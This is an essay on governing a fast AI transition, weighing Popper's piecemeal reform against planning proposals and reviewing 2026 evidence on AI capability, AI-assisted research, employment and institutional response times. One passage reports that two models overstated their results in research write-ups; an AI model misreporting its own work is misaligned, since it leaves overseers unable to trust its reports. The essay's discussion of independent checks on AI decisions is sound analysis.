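Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program in a 2023 essay, "My Techno-Optimism". He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. Buterin wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, especially those that don't put one authority in charge of protecting everyone. His examples include better indoor air filtering against disease, software with far fewer security flaws, and X's Community Notes, where a correction appears only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

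Most of these technologies reduce the damage done while a government is still responding, and some let people act without waiting for it. A school with good air filters has some protection against a new virus before anyone has identified it. The program also fits Popper's advice about bad rulers, because a ruler who controls all the defenses can withdraw them from opponents. It overlaps with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but Buterin puts more weight on decentralization and on choosing which technologies to advance first.

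It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies favor defense. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. d/acc also offers little help with harms that have no attacker, such as a collapse in demand for office workers. Buterin doesn't rely on d/acc alone. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that governments prepare the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if defenses were not ready in time.

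### Schooling, elections and consent

Some effects take years to appear, however fast institutions act. A child who starts school with an AI tutor at six will be eighteen before anyone knows how well that education prepared her for adult life. Reformers can use early signs instead, such as reading scores after a year, but an early sign is useful only if it still predicts the later result. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. In 1989 a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Reading scores might also mislead if children learned to pass the tests with their tutor's help. For effects this slow, it is better to keep the decision reversible, for example by continuing to train teachers who can teach without AI, even though that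 costs money.

Elections are less rigid than schooling. In parliamentary systems, a government can lose power at any time, and it can reverse a policy while still in office. On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold British bonds, a new finance minister canceled nearly all the cuts on October 17, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation three days later. But bond investors reacted within hours, and there is no similarly fast market reaction when children stop learning to read. Citizens' panels could give governments more frequent criticism between elections, but they lack the power to dismiss a government, which was Popper's test of democracy.

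Consent also takes time, because people have to hear about a proposal, talk it over and organize against it if they object. Using AI to save that time may make them less willing to accept the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public consultation, such as summarizing arguments, and randomly varied whether AI or people would do them. Respondents were less interested in taking part and expected a worse discussion when AI would do the work. People who saw more risk in AI were especially reluctant, so an AI-run consultation could miss many of the citizens most worried about AI. But these were reactions to descriptions, and experience may change them. In the 2024 experiment, participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and still often preferred them.

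The best reply is to seek consent before the emergency. A legislature can spend two years debating what should happen if unemployment rises by three percentage points, and the measure it passes can take effect within a week of the rise, with full democratic authority. For harms that nobody foresaw, a government can act first with a measure that expires unless the legislature approves it within a few months.

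### Who checks the result

The most dangerous way to speed up reform would be to let one AI system propose a measure, carry it out and report whether it worked. Popper's method works only if someone can discover that the reformers were wrong. If the system is wrong about what causes unemployment, it may design a bad measure and then misread the results for the same reason. The problem can arise even in careful research. Li and colleagues used the same language model to guide people's reflection and to score the discussions that followed. To check the scores, they compared them with those of a second model from the same company and with human ratings of 108 messages. A government would also need this kind of check.

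Asking the same system again gives little protection against mistakes. In He's tests, taking the majority of ten answers to each question raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. A second system may not help much either if it comes from the same supplier or was trained on the same data.

Human reviewers are slower than AI, but they don't have to check every decision. Suppose an automated benefits office wrongly decides 2% of its claims. A random sample of 150 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether the office decides ten thousand claims a month or ten million. People can therefore check a very fast system without working faster themselves, provided they choose the sample, see the original evidence and reach their own view before learning what the AI decided. A small sample also gives reviewers time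 to be careful. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) conclude from a review of 130 studies that human reviewers working at high speed get tired and begin to approve whatever the machine produces.

Sampling finds errors only among the decisions in the files. Many of the dockers in the unemployment example would never have filed a claim, because they knew they didn't qualify, so no sample of claims would have included them. Officials would still have needed the union and the newspapers to learn about them.

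## The view that large, rapid transitions need comprehensive planning

Faster correction helps an institution only while the institutions around it keep working. An unemployment fund, for example, depends on contributions from wages. If 5% of the workforce is unemployed and everyone with a job earns the same, each worker must contribute about 2.6% of their wage to give the unemployed half pay. If AI left half the workforce without jobs, each worker would have to contribute 50%. Officials could revise the rate every week and still not save the fund, and pensions and income tax depend on the same wages. Some writers conclude that a society changing this much and this quickly must redesign its institutions together. People have argued over that conclusion since the 1940s.

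### Mannheim's case for planning

The sociologist Karl Mannheim moved to Britain in 1933, after the Nazis dismissed him from his post in Frankfurt. In *Mensch und Gesellschaft im Zeitalter des Umbaus* (1935) and its enlarged English edition, *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction* (1940), he argued that communism and fascism rose because political organization had not adapted to new social, economic and technological conditions (*Planning versus the market*, 2021). He thought liberal democracies would have to plan much more of their economic and social life to avoid the same disorder.

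Mannheim distinguished three ways people shape their institutions. They may stumble on a practice and keep it because it works. They may invent an institution, such as an insurance fund, for a definite purpose and leave its effects on other institutions to chance. Or they may plan, which for Mannheim meant deliberately regulating how institutions affect one another. Piecemeal reform is mostly invention. Mannheim thought that invention had been good enough while institutions were fairly separate, but that modern industry had tied them together. He pointed out that a railway accident disrupts far more than the breakdown of a stagecoach.

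Mannheim wanted planners to control certain key positions and steer the rest of society from there, rather than direct everything, while elections and parliaments continued. He compared the task to changing the wheels of a train while it is moving. *Man and Society*, The Spectator's review of his book, explained that the hard question was which areas of life to organize and which to leave to individuals and voluntary associations. Mannheim called his answer "planning for freedom".

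Mannheim also argued for planning on defensive grounds. Governments already had powerful techniques for influencing large populations, which he regarded as neutral tools, and if democracies did not learn to use them well, others would use them badly. In *Diagnosis of our time*, a collection of wartime essays, he wrote that Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States were all moving toward a planned society. He thought the only open question was whether the planning would be good or bad.

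It is hard to tell how much freedom Mannheim's plan would have left. He held that any planning requires a smaller role for politics, by which he meant the struggle between rival groups, but the dockers got their complaint heard through that kind of struggle. Partisan Review (1951) concluded from his last book that "planning for freedom" meant central planning after all, and noted that he dismissed Roosevelt's New Deal as piecemeal.

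### Popper's and Hayek's replies

Popper considered Mannheim's *Man and Society* the most elaborate statement of a holistic program he knew, and he singled it out for criticism in *The Poverty of Historicism*. One of his arguments was that controlling all social relations is logically impossible, because every new control creates new relations that also need controlling. For example, if a government appoints inspectors to supervise AI companies, somebody must then supervise how the inspectors deal with the companies. This argument rules out total control, but Mannheim's program required control of only the key positions.

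Popper's argument about knowledge is a stronger objection to comprehensive planning. He wrote that planners can easily centralize power but cannot centralize the knowledge spread over many individual minds, which they would need to use that power wisely. Since they cannot find out what millions of people want, they are tempted to make people more alike through education and propaganda.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) rejected the idea that technology leaves societies no choice. He described people who assert that the industrial system cannot continue without collectivist planning and infer that totalitarian forms of life are also inevitable. He answered that no social science can support such a sweeping prophecy. A claim that AI makes comprehensive planning unavoidable would need the same kind of support from social science.

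The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that complexity is a reason against central planning rather than for it. Central direction would be easy if conditions were so simple that one board could survey all the relevant facts. As the facts multiply, no center can collect them and send out instructions quickly enough, so people who know the local facts must make the decisions. Hayek thought that only prices under competition could coordinate those decisions.

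If new data centers need a lot of copper, its price rises, and a plumber switches to plastic pipe without knowing anything about data centers. No official has to compare the two uses. Hayek compared a business owner watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. But prices work this way only if no producer can control them, and a handful of companies might control the computing power on which everyone else depends. In that case, Hayek's argument would support breaking up or regulating those companies before leaving the economy alone.

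AI weakens another part of his case, because a ministry that could analyze every payment, shipment and job advertisement would have far more information than any planning board had in 1944. But shops and factories would have AI too, and would change their prices, products and suppliers more often, so the ministry would have more to follow. Some facts also do not exist until people try things. An accountant who loses her job to AI may need a few months to find out what she wants to do next, and the ministry could not learn this sooner from any database.

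Hayek conceded that competition does not adequately solve many problems of crowded cities, and that some inventions might benefit everybody only if nearly everybody used them at once. A system for proving that a telephone caller is human might be one of these. He would usually have given up the immediate gain, because nobody can predict which of several competing methods will lead to something better. That policy is reasonable for cars, one of his examples, but less so when waiting a few years lets fraudsters empty people's bank accounts. He was more convincing when he warned that modern technology makes a planning authority's power much more dangerous.

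### Marcuse and structural change

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse attacked Popper from the left. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) argued that the worst evils of the time began in society's basic institutions and spread into every part of life. He meant the fading differences between war and peace, private life and publicity, and truth and propaganda. These evils had grown in countries with many parties and gradual reform, so he saw little reason to expect more gradual reform to cure them and thought the remedy might have to be a change in the structure of society. He also complained that Popper called aims utopian when industry had already made them possible.

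Some harms from AI could be structural in this sense. If every AI company shortens its safety tests because a slower company would lose customers, persuading one company to test longer will mostly move business to its rivals, so the government has to change the conditions under which all of them compete. The failing unemployment fund also has a structural fault, because no contribution rate can replace the wages that have disappeared.

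Yet a legislature can repair each of these faults without redesigning society. It can require the same tests of every AI company and pay for unemployment benefits with a tax on profits. These reforms are large but still piecemeal in Popper's sense, because officials can compare the results with what they expected. Marcuse's objection is strong against adjusting one institution while leaving the surrounding ones fixed. It gives much less support to changing all of them according to a single plan, because people would still need a way to discover if the new structure was worse than the old.

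### If rebuilding took five years instead of fifty

Several of Popper's objections to rebuilding a whole society depend on his assumption that it would take a very long time. If AI did most of the design and construction, a government might hope to finish in five years.

Popper thought a comprehensive project was unlikely to reach its goal during its designers' lifetimes, and that if their successors pursued a different ideal, people might have suffered for nothing. This objection would lose much of its force if the project took only five years, because one team could complete it. In a democracy, though, that team might lose an election halfway through. If the project ran from just after one election to just before the next, voters could not judge it until it was complete, and any delay would give the government a reason to postpone the vote.

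Popper also expected ideals to change during the work, so that steps already taken might lead away from the new aim. A rapid transition weakens this objection only in part. It leaves less time for new generations to replace old ones. If a country has equal numbers of voters at every age from 18 to 80, about 8% of them will be new after five years and about 81% after fifty. But people also change their minds because of what they live through, and Popper expected the rebuilding to be a time of political and spiritual revolutions. If most people stopped working for a living within five years, their ideas about property, education and a good life might change as much as in fifty ordinary years.

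A short plan would certainly impose hardship for less time. Its supporters could also cite Popper, who allowed that a fairly concrete and realizable end may justify temporary measures that a more distant ideal never could. But a near deadline does not make an end concrete. Building a fair society for the age of AI by 2032 is not a concrete end in the way that vaccinating every adult by June is, and officials could use it to excuse almost anything.

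A shorter schedule also gives planners more reason to ignore complaints. Two months of public hearings would take up 0.3% of a fifty-year program but 3% of a five-year one. If the government silences its critics to save time, it loses the information it most needs in the years when it is making most of its mistakes. It may also continue the censorship after the five years are over because it finds it useful.

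A faster project gives planners even less of the practical experience that Popper said they lacked, and AI simulations cannot supply it. Over fifty years, planners could see how the first new schools and towns turned out before they built the rest, but over five they would have to commit to nearly everything before the first results came in.

Planners can fairly reply that piecemeal reformers would also be short of experience. In a very fast transition, many things change at once whether or not anyone plans them, and the old institutions were made for conditions that no longer exist. This makes doing nothing look worse and small reforms harder to judge, but it does not make a single design for everything more likely to be right. Officials can repair a failed limited reform while other institutions still support people, but if a design for everything fails, people may have nothing to fall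 back on. Popper added that powerful interests become tied to the success of a great experiment, so fewer people in authority will want to hear that it is failing.

### Planning one domain

Hayek observed that experts could reach almost any technical ideal fairly quickly if humanity made it its sole aim. But people have many aims. The motorist wants highways, the lover of the countryside wants the old landscape, and the health reformer wants to clear away insanitary cottages that other people find picturesque. Each supports planning because each imagines that the plan will follow their own wishes. Hayek's example of a technical ideal achieved was the German motor roads, which were magnificent but carried less traffic than many secondary roads in England.

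This conflict is much smaller within a single domain where people broadly agree on the aim. Cornelissen quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and experts can settle those. Almost everyone wants fewer people to die in pandemics, for example. A government could plan its pandemic defense as a whole, including sewage testing for new viruses, screening of synthetic DNA orders, mask stockpiles, and standing contracts with vaccine factories. It should design these together, since a vaccine developed in weeks saves few lives if no factory is ready to make it.

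Such a plan can also have a clear test. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce that to 100 days. Officials can rehearse parts of the process every year and find out whether they are getting closer to that target.

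The campaign against smallpox pursued a total aim with piecemeal methods, which health workers revised as they went. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified program to eliminate the disease everywhere, at first mainly by vaccinating at least 80% of the population in affected countries. In eastern Nigeria, a team that included the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so it searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped outbreaks even though far fewer than 80% of people were protected. Other countries adopted the method, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

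However, the borders between domains are uncertain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health policy extended to schooling, work, worship and funerals. People outside the health ministry must be able to tell its officials when a measure does too much harm. Otherwise, a plan for one domain can gradually become a plan for the others.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger that could make such borders very hard to keep. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

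Nuclear weapons turned out to require rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way to release the same energy with some glass, some metal and a source of electricity. Millions of people could then build a bomb, a few would use it, and cities could hardly survive. He argues that luck, more than good policy, has spared people such a discovery.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and some people would do terrible things if they could. His two most general remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. With both,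 a government could stop almost any individual from building a catastrophic weapon, and an international body could stop any government from refusing to cooperate.

Faster progress would leave less time to create either. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of research at the usual pace brings a 0.1% chance of a black ball. The chance over a century is then about 10%. If AI produced the same inventions in ten years, the world would face the same 10% chance within a decade, and would have only that decade to negotiate treaties that might take several.

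Bostrom does not say that governments should build this system now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a despot could use strong surveillance and global governance, and that building the capacity for them is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

This proposal is not comprehensive planning in Popper's sense, because it contains no design for how people should live. Its aim is narrow, but it might require very broad surveillance. If anyone could build a devastating weapon in a kitchen, the authorities would have to monitor people's homes. Whether they need that much power depends on the weapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, only requires a government to monitor a limited number of companies, but it stops working if cheap equipment lets people make the DNA at home.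 Governments would do well to look for measures this narrow first, and Bostrom's argument is most persuasive where none exist.

### A halt and a long reflection

Some people want an international halt to the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a "Statement on Superintelligence" in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid training runs above a set size, restrict some AI research and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips.

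*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, comes closer to a plan for the whole transition. Its first phase would prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would then build stable international institutions, and people would wait until these were in place before developing transformative AI under human control.

These proposals would require great power over one industry, and that power could do serious political harm. They would still leave pensions, schools and most other institutions open to ordinary reform, and governments could lift the ban if it turned out to be a mistake. A halt can therefore be global without being a plan for the whole of society. It does need a condition for ending, and "broad scientific consensus" is hard to test because people will disagree about which scientists count and how many must agree.

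The long reflection is more ambitious. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three stages. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future. It would then take as long as necessary, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is best, while avoiding irreversible steps. Finally, it would set about achieving that future. Most people could get on with their lives during the reflection.

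Popper's objection that ideals change while a plan is being carried out does not count against Ord's long reflection, which is meant to let them change. Cornelissen argues that Popper's idea of rationality can account for the choice of means but not the choice of ends. A piecemeal reformer can discover whether a benefit reduces poverty, but needs some other kind of reasoning to decide whether people should settle other planets or create new kinds of minds. The long reflection addresses this weakness by setting aside time for that reasoning.

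But Ord hopes the long reflection will eventually reach a final answer, which Popper thought no rational method could supply. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 blog post that a long reflection would need a strong world government to stop anyone from taking a forbidden step, and that such a government might never give up its power. Somebody would also have to decide which steps were irreversible. A ban on settling other stars is fairly easy to define, but it would be nearly impossible to define a ban on irreversible changes to culture or family life, and trying to enforce it could stop the experiments from which people learn how they want to live.

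In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill considers a full version of the long reflection unlikely. He would be content with a world that keeps many options open and lets different cultures try different ways of living. A more modest plan like this is easier to defend because it requires people to delay a few identifiable decisions without requiring them ever to agree about the rest.

### Preparation, rules and blueprints

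People use the word "planning" for activities that need very different amounts of knowledge. For example, a government that fears mass unemployment from AI can build a payment system able to reach every household within a week. It can do this before it knows who will lose work or how much they will need. If the jobs never disappear, it will have wasted some money.

A government can also make general rules. Parliament might extend unemployment benefits automatically in a downturn, as the American trigger does, or make any company using an AI system pay for the damage the system causes. Such rules do not determine which occupations should survive. Hayek compared this kind of law to a highway code, which governs how people drive but not where they go. Popper took a similar position, according to Partisan Review, and wanted governments to plan the economy's framework rather than every economic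 decision. A bad rule can hurt many people at once, but legislators can usually identify the clause that caused the harm and amend it.

A government following a blueprint would go much further. It might decide that 30% of adults will work in nursing and child care by 2035, set their pay, choose the towns where they will live and redesign the schools to train them. To get this right, it would have to know what machines will be able to do, what people will want and how each part of the plan will affect the others. If robots turned out to be good nurses, the government could not simply change the 30% target, because the schools, wages and new houses would all depend on it.

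Mannheim blurs these differences by offering only a choice between good and bad planning. A society can prepare thoroughly and adopt strong rules without a blueprint. Reformers can also keep their ideals. Popper said that a piecemeal politician may have a picture of the perfect society in mind, as long as the work does not depend on achieving that society.

The differences can shrink in practice. A tax code with a separate rate for every occupation directs people almost as firmly as a comprehensive plan would. Preparation can also create a means of control. A payment system that can reach every household within a week can just as quickly cut off a household that has joined a protest. The legislature should therefore decide who may stop a payment, and how people can appeal, before officials build the system.

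## How fast AI is moving and how fast institutions respond

How much a government needs to prepare in advance depends on how much time it will have to respond later. AI capabilities seem to be growing too fast for legislatures to keep up, but the unemployment rate suggests no hurry. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the software tasks that the best public AI models could complete grew from about an hour of skilled human work to as much as 27 hours. Over the same twenty months, American unemployment fell from 4.2% to 4.0%.

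### Longer tasks

The nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's older data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

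A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length with checkable answers, and its user still has to find out which attempts went wrong. A horizon of that length therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an engineer for three days.

The human completion times are also uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included and found that the doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

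Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks at work are messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, with data OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. By his calculation, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and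 nine minutes at Google. Naam derived his benchmark estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. Employees may also give models tasks that nobody could complete. But real workplaces contain such tasks, and a government worried about jobs should care more about performance at work than on tests.

METR has added some tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI found a similar division in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The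 three measures that showed faster progress mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### AI as an AI researcher

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

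METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an internal capability score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

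These results are compatible because a model that can't find a good research idea can still write the code for a researcher's idea, run the experiment and report the outcome by morning. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But its conclusion about causes rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

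In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such an effect. AI capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms also takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number is very uncertain, but it shows how much of a gain can be lost between one stage and the next, since researchers who work ten times as fast produce models that improve only twice as fast.

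Even if the pace of AI progress doubles, it may not keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no staff or computing power. Suppose algorithms become 10% more efficient. Growth in efficiency then speeds up by itself if the yearly amount of further improvement rises by more than 10%, and slows down if it rises by less.

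Two effects determine which happens. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The condition is

ε₁ + (ε₂ × ε₃) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε₁ measures how past algorithmic progress directly affects new progress, ε₂ measures how strongly better algorithms raise AI capability, and ε₃ measures how strongly greater capability speeds up the search. With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the total would be 0.7 and progress would gradually slow. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, ε₃ would be 1.6, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

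Using existing data, the paper estimates that its condition requires each one-point rise on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase the condition requires. The authors say the gain per point has been rising. Their paper came out in September, before METR's report on Anthropic.

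Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at Forethought, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Labor has increased greatly without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, but that shortage could come later.

### Use and employment

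Many people have adopted AI quickly, but fewer have reorganized their work around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It also found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

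About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

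The measured effect on layoffs is small. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people a month. Companies' explanations aren't reliable, however, since a firm may attribute cuts to AI when the reason was poor sales, or may avoid mentioning AI when it contributed.

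AI may be having a larger, less visible effect on hiring. A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired. AI is one possible cause, but the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, long before AI agents could do much office work. Interest rates had been rising for a year by then, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

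### Why the two sets of figures diverge

Part of the difference comes from how the two are measured. A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can double ten times in a row, but the share of American businesses using AI is already a quarter and would reach 100% after doubling twice. Even very fast adoption will therefore look slow next to exponential growth.

AI's economic value also depends on its reliability. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all be done right, a model that succeeds at each task half the time would finish the whole job about once in a thousand attempts. At 99% reliability, it would finish nine times in ten. Most of the economic value therefore comes well after the first impressive demonstration, and it may come suddenly.

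Organizations also need time to change how they work, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Herrera (2026) makes the point more broadly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*. He expects trouble when investment, technical capability, organizations and governance move at different speeds, because one part of society comes to depend on changes that another hasn't made. Herrera offers a framework rather than measurements, but Cotra's arithmetic roughly illustrates the first step. If a tenfold gain for researchers becomes a twofold gain in model progress, the first-year effect on an insurance company may be too small to find in its accounts.

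The employment figures show that AI had not yet changed the labor market very much by late 2026, but they don't show that the AI figures are wrong. They are weak evidence about 2029, because the same figures would appear at the start of either a slow transition or a fast one.

### Five responses, stage by stage

Institutions' response times vary even more than the measurements of AI. The table divides each of five cases into noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. People can rarely date the start of a harm exactly, so the table dates the slow cases from an early warning or an official review.

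| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 14 months, from a European Commission white paper (February 2020) to the proposal (April 2021) | 39 months, to entry into force (August 2024) | Up to 40 months, to the date the Commission later proposed for many high-risk systems (December 2027) |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 years, from the first scientific warning (1974) to the discovery of the ozone hole (1985) | 28 months, to signature (September 1987) | About 8 years, until rich countries had nearly stopped making the main chemicals (January 1996) |
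| US case against Google's search monopoly | 15 months, from a government review (July 2019) to the lawsuit (October 2020) | 59 months, to the ruling on remedies (September 2025) | Six years of court-ordered changes, subject to appeal |
| US pandemic relief | About a week in March 2020 | 8 days, from bill to law (March 19 to 27) | 2 weeks to the first direct payments, but months for some unemployment claims |
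| PHP security fixes | Security researchers found two flaws in AI-assisted audits | Developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026 | Each website's owner had to install them |

The EU AI Act shows how a problem can change while legislators are working on it. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and lawmakers added such rules before passing the Act. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

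The Google case moved even more slowly relative to the market it concerned. The government sued over search two years before ChatGPT existed. When Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies after five years of litigation, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he cited competition from it as one reason not to make Google sell its browser. The fifteen months in the table also understate the length of the noticing stage, since federal officials had closed an earlier investigation of Google search in 2013.

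In protecting the ozone layer, the longest delay was in getting convincing evidence. Some governments acted before they had it. The United States, for example, banned most spray cans containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978. The Montreal Protocol originally required countries only to halve production of the main chemicals, but it let them tighten the limits as they learned more. They did so quickly, agreeing in 1990 to stop production by 2000 and in 1992 to stop by 1996. This piecemeal reform worked because the damage developed over decades.

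Congress passed its pandemic relief law in eight days because lawmakers could see the damage, such as closed restaurants, without waiting for a study. The Senate voted 96 to 0 the day before figures released on March 26 showed a record 3.3 million new unemployment claims. The tax authority already had bank details for millions of households and could pay them in April. Unemployment benefits went out much less smoothly. After years of neglected maintenance, some states still ran their systems on decades-old software, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who could program in COBOL, a language from 1959. Those systems could not easily calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress gave every recipient an extra $600 a week. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra found that most eligible workers could therefore collect more than they had earned.

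The PHP case was faster still. Word of the flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Developers could write one fix for everyone, but no central authority could install it everywhere, so a small clinic with no technical staff might remain exposed long after the BBC was safe.

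Five chosen cases can't show how fast institutions respond on average, but they suggest that speed depends heavily on whether the harm is obvious and whether a tool for dealing with it already exists. The relief law and the PHP fixes had both advantages, while a gradual fall in hiring has neither, at least in most countries.

### The arithmetic of a three-year law

If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade", a law that took three years to pass would span thirty years of ordinary technological change. Similarly, a telephone law drafted in 1995 and passed unchanged in 2025 would contain outdated clauses on pay phones. The tenfold pace is a forecast, and it applies only to technology.

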